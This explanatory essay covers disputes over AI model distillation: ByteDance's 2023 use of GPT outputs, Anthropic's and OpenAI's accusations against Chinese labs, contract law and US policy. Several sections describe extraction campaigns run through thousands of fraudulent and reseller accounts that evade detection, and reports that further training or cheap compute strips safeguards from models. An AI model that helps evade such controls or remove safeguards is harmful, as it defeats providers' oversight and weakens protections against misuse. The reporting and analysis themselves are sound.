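Zhu Wenjia made the fullest technical case at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026. He led Project Seed in 2023 and is now responsible for post-training, according to *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026). Post-training turns a base model, already pre-trained on a vast body of text, into a useful assistant.

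Zhu conceded that distillation would be the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reported that one of his objections was that distillation would become less useful. Much of its present value lies in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Zhu expects future models to do more of this reasoning in internal numerical form, leaving less readable text for another company to learn from.

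His other objection was that distilled data makes it hard to tell whether a team's own work is any good. Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot company, pre-trains one model on carefully selected text and another on a careless scrape of the web. The models score 60 and 50 on a test. Lantern then trains both on a million answers from a larger company's model, and they score 78 and 77. Its product has improved, but its engineers can now barely tell whether the careful selection was worth the effort. They also don't know how the larger company produced such good answers, so they have learned little about making their own.

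Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* adds that Seed's management admitted the team was still well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the company could suffer badly if the strategy failed.

The objection about hidden feedback would also have applied in 2023. Zhu probably knows better than almost anyone what his team did with GPT's answers that year and whether using them hindered its work. But none of the 25 points that 邓 and 张 published from his talk concerns ByteDance's use of GPT in 2023.

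### Who else vouches for the April 2023 rule

ByteDance's case rests partly on its claim that it banned GPT-generated training data in April 2023. By August 2026 many outlets were repeating the claim, which made it look better supported than it is. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) took the date from Pekingnology, and Pekingnology took it from Luo's article, which may have relied on ByteDance's statement of December 2023. 胡说成理 mentions the rule without giving a source.

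高 attributes it to a person close to Seed. That person may be a second witness or may be repeating the company's statement, since the article appeared after Luo's. Nobody has published the rule or named a source outside ByteDance and its associates who saw it. The rule may well have existed, since Heath's documents included a later order to the same effect, but the only sources for its date are ByteDance and people close to it.

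Gao also quotes an unnamed executive at another large Chinese company, who said that ByteDance distilled at first too, until Zhang decided that the company had to take the longer road. This contradicts the image of ByteDance as opposed to distillation from the start. However, it is gossip from a competitor, with no date or model specified, and it may refer only to the GPT use that ByteDance has already admitted.

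### ByteDance's absence from the accusations

Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) of distilling Claude, but not ByteDance. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese developers in a joint advisory of distilling American models on a huge scale. The advisory's summary lists the same five companies and StepFun, but not ByteDance.

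If the agencies had had good evidence of a large ByteDance campaign, they would probably have used it. They named StepFun, a far smaller company, and ByteDance has had Washington's attention for years because of TikTok.

This is very weak evidence about 2023. The agencies describe campaigns "since at least late 2024", more than a year after ByteDance says it cleaned its data. They also use the word "including" before naming the six companies, so the list may be incomplete. Anthropic can see who sends prompts to Claude, but OpenAI and Microsoft hold the records of ByteDance's GPT use.

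The methods also differ. Anthropic's accusations concern thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, and the agencies describe proxy services that hide where a request comes from. In 2023 ByteDance bought its access from Microsoft as an approved customer, so a search for fake accounts would not have found it, whatever it did with the model's answers.

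## The dispute over training on rivals' outputs

Many other developers trained on OpenAI's outputs in 2023, some of them openly. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 tasks written by people. They acknowledged that OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models and gave this as one reason for banning commercial use of Alpaca.

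Academic researchers trained Vicuna, another chatbot from the same month, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so they didn't need the API for training data. They then used GPT-4 to score Vicuna's answers against ChatGPT's.

Companies were less open about training on rivals' outputs. In March 2023 The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, a well-known Google researcher, had resigned after warning managers that the team building Google's chatbot, Bard, was using ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. Google told The Verge that it had not trained Bard on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT. Naveen Rao, co-founder of the AI company MosaicML, said that many start-ups were taking the risk.

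ByteDance was therefore not unusual in using GPT's answers, but few others who did so had as much money or were building a product meant to match GPT-4.

### Whether a court would enforce the ban

The simplest argument against distillation is that the customer promised not to do it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that an American court would enforce that promise. Copyright protects human authorship, so most chatbot answers have no copyright to license. A developer could still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and enforcing a ban on reusing text that nobody owns looks a lot like that. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition would be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. They also noted that developers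 had suspended some accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction.

American courts have disagreed about this kind of contract. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted how a buyer could use a telephone directory on disc, even though copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, much as OpenAI doesn't own what GPT writes for a customer.

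A contract binds only those who agree to it. Vicuna's developers took their training conversations from a public website, so OpenAI would have had trouble showing that they had agreed to any terms covering that text. ByteDance had applied to Microsoft for access and accepted its terms, which would have made it much easier to sue. A provider can also suspend an account without going to court, as OpenAI did with ByteDance's in December 2023.

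Providers may have grounds for complaint against the companies accused in 2026 even without the competing-model clause. If a laboratory opens thousands of accounts under false names from a country that the provider doesn't serve, the provider can object to the deception and to the evasion of its regional ban.

### Free-riding and the labs' own training data

Developers of leading models spend heavily on research, and a rival that trains on those models' outputs, a practice called distillation, gets some of the benefit without paying for the failed experiments. One sponsor of a bill on the subject said that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

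How much a rival saves by distillation is harder to say. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. But DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not meant as the full cost of the model.

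One retort is that American labs used other people's work in a similar way. They built their models largely from text collected from the open internet, and critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse them of taking it without consent or payment, as Johnson points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

This is a charge of hypocrisy, and it doesn't make distillation harmless. It does weaken one of the labs' arguments, though. If a company may train on a novelist's work because learning from text differs from copying it, a rival can say the same about learning from the company's chatbot. The company can answer that its customers made a promise and the novelist's readers didn't. That puts the weight back on the contract, which is the part Henderson and Lemley doubt. (Many websites also forbid scraping in their terms, so even this distinction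 is less clean than it sounds.)

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as widely used and legitimate, for instance when a lab makes a smaller version of its own model. China's Commerce Ministry also called it a neutral technique when it rejected the American accusations on 9 September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, but this doesn't answer the complaint, which is about permission.

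### Safeguards in the copied model

Anthropic also objects to illicit distillation on safety grounds. It trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it considers models built through such distillation "unlikely to retain those safeguards", though it cites no test of this.

A model trained on another model's answers could plausibly fail to learn that model's safeguards. Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot company, collects a million answers about programming from a larger model. Hardly any of them will be refusals, so Lantern's model will learn to program without learning what to decline. If Lantern also asks dangerous questions, the data will include refusals, which Lantern can keep or delete. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that further training can weaken a model's existing safeguards even when the new data is harmless, and one of the datasets they used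 was Alpaca's. But they started with models that already had safeguards, unlike a company building a new model on someone else's answers.

A laboratory can also add its own safeguards after distillation. Outsiders can test the accused companies' finished models to see whether the companies did this, and the results would be better evidence than a general claim about distillation.

For open-weight models, the origin of the safeguards may hardly matter. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned in a joint November 2026 report that users could strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Users could do this no matter how the developer had trained the model. The safety argument against distillation then depends on whether distillation gave the developer dangerous abilities sooner than independent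 work would have, which is much harder to establish.

### Fair competition or a ladder kicked away

Providers see the clause as a reasonable condition of sale, because a company that sells answers shouldn't have to let customers use them to build its replacement. Critics see it as a way for the leading companies to keep their lead. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Henderson and Lemley, who have no obvious stake in China's success, also worry that such terms restrict competition and discourage honest research.

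OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all imposed some version of the ban, so a company that wants to train on answers from the best closed models may not be able to avoid it by switching providers. The ban also applies to more companies as the providers expand into new markets. A firm building a specialised coding model might not have competed with OpenAI in 2021, but it does now.

A rival can still hire people to write examples, do its own research, or train on open-weight models whose licences permit it. Those routes are slower or give weaker results, which is roughly what the providers intend. I would be surprised if an argument about fairness settled the dispute, since both sides are describing the same effect on rivals.

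### From leaked documents to usage logs

The evidence against ByteDance came from inside the company, but since 2025 most accusations have come from providers that examined their own records. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their outputs.

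Anthropic published larger numbers that month, and the numbers kept growing:

| Date | Accuser | Accused | What the provider counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Five campaigns, the largest by Alibaba | Nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them Alibaba's |
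| September 2026 | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days |

The June figures come from a letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The later totals appear in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), an article on a French technology site.

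Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks average about 27 per account per day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a provider looking at one account would see nothing odd. To detect such a campaign, it has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending variations on the same prompts, paying with the same cards or working to the same timetable. Anthropic says it did this and linked the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses and request metadata. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to specific researchers. The laboratories mostly reached Claude through resellers, which ran networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

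If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence of who was making the requests. Outsiders mostly have to trust that description, because Anthropic has published summaries rather than the logs. OpenAI gave less evidence. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf, but cited no technical evidence and declined to provide any "for security reasons". OpenAI also wasn't sure that all the activity was related.

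The totals may also overstate distillation. Resellers mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, so an account's traffic may include ordinary requests, such as for help with homework. The laboratories' own engineers also used Claude for ordinary work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for internal software development. That breaks Anthropic's regional ban, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax also trained on the outputs.

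The laboratories' requests also varied. DeepSeek accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, and in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. Anthropic says that Claude served as a reward model, meaning that its grades were used to train DeepSeek's model to repeat the attempts that scored well. This is close to the "annotation" that ByteDance admitted to in 2023. Anthropic counts grading as distillation when the grades are used in training.

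Logs don't show what a laboratory did with the answers. It might have trained on all of them, thrown most away or used them to test its own model. Repetitive prompts aimed at one valuable skill make training the most likely purpose. Anthropic's strongest evidence is probably against MiniMax, because Anthropic was monitoring the traffic before MiniMax released the model in question and could compare it with the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that only wanted help with its software might also switch to a better model, but probably not so fast and on such a scale.

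ByteDance, by contrast, admitted that GPT's output had gone into its training data, but nobody has published how much.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot had a platform for switching quickly between access routes to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government had reached this conclusion, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment. The Next Web reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called K3 "pretty good" but would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation.

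People dispute the claim partly because Moonshot would have had only about two weeks to distil Fable. That is far too short to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it might be long enough to improve one that was nearly finished. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, a laboratory could collect more than nine million exchanges in two weeks, and the last stages of training need much less data than the first. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's outputs in the last stages of K3's training, but describing K3 as "distilled from Fable" could still be quite misleading about where most of its ability came from.

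Two documents from September support the weaker version of the claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, but does not name the company in its overview. Neither passage gives the share of K3's training data that came from Fable or estimates how much worse K3 would have been without it.

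OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot adds little evidence about how K3 was trained. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked between 24 and 28 July, after Kratsios had already complained about the finished K3, so most of it must have been for something other than K3.

Some details in the advisory should also make readers cautious. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released the first versions of both by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but even then their dates don't fit. Among the models Moonshot distilled, the advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use. The agencies evidently did not check every line, though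 none of this refutes the main accusation.

Nobody outside Moonshot can settle the dispute, because that would require either disclosing Moonshot's training data or repeating the last stages of K3's training without Fable's answers and comparing the results.

### Washington's response

In an April 2026 White House memo, Kratsios accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, ASIS International reported. The government promised to share intelligence with the labs. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose financial sanctions on Chinese companies and add them to the Entity List, according to The Next Web. American firms need a licence to export controlled technology to companies on that list.

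Kratsios distinguished "large-scale, covert" distillation from legitimate uses. That description fits distillation through fake accounts and resellers much better than ByteDance's licensed access in 2023.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, share what they found with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers when they suspected distillation. Altering answers makes the copied data less useful without alerting whoever is copying it. It could also give honest customers worse answers without warning, since a provider guarding against 27 ordinary-looking requests a day will sometimes suspect the wrong people.

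The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. The committees had held classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so their conclusion is only partly independent of it. Much of their own investigation was instead about the spread of cheap Chinese models among American businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash. They recommended building an American open-weight alternative as well as punishing illicit extraction.

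The report also gives a reason to doubt how much the Entity List can achieve. Z.ai was already on the list when it released a model that NIST, a US standards agency, called the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. A listing makes it harder for a company to get chips and other American technology, but doesn't stop it from sending prompts through a reseller.

Congress has been slower. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, as part of a package of export-control bills, according to the House Select Committee on China. In October members of both parties proposed a milder bill under which NIST would write guidance on countering distillation. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283 and sanction the laboratories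 involved, which suggests that neither had happened by then. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
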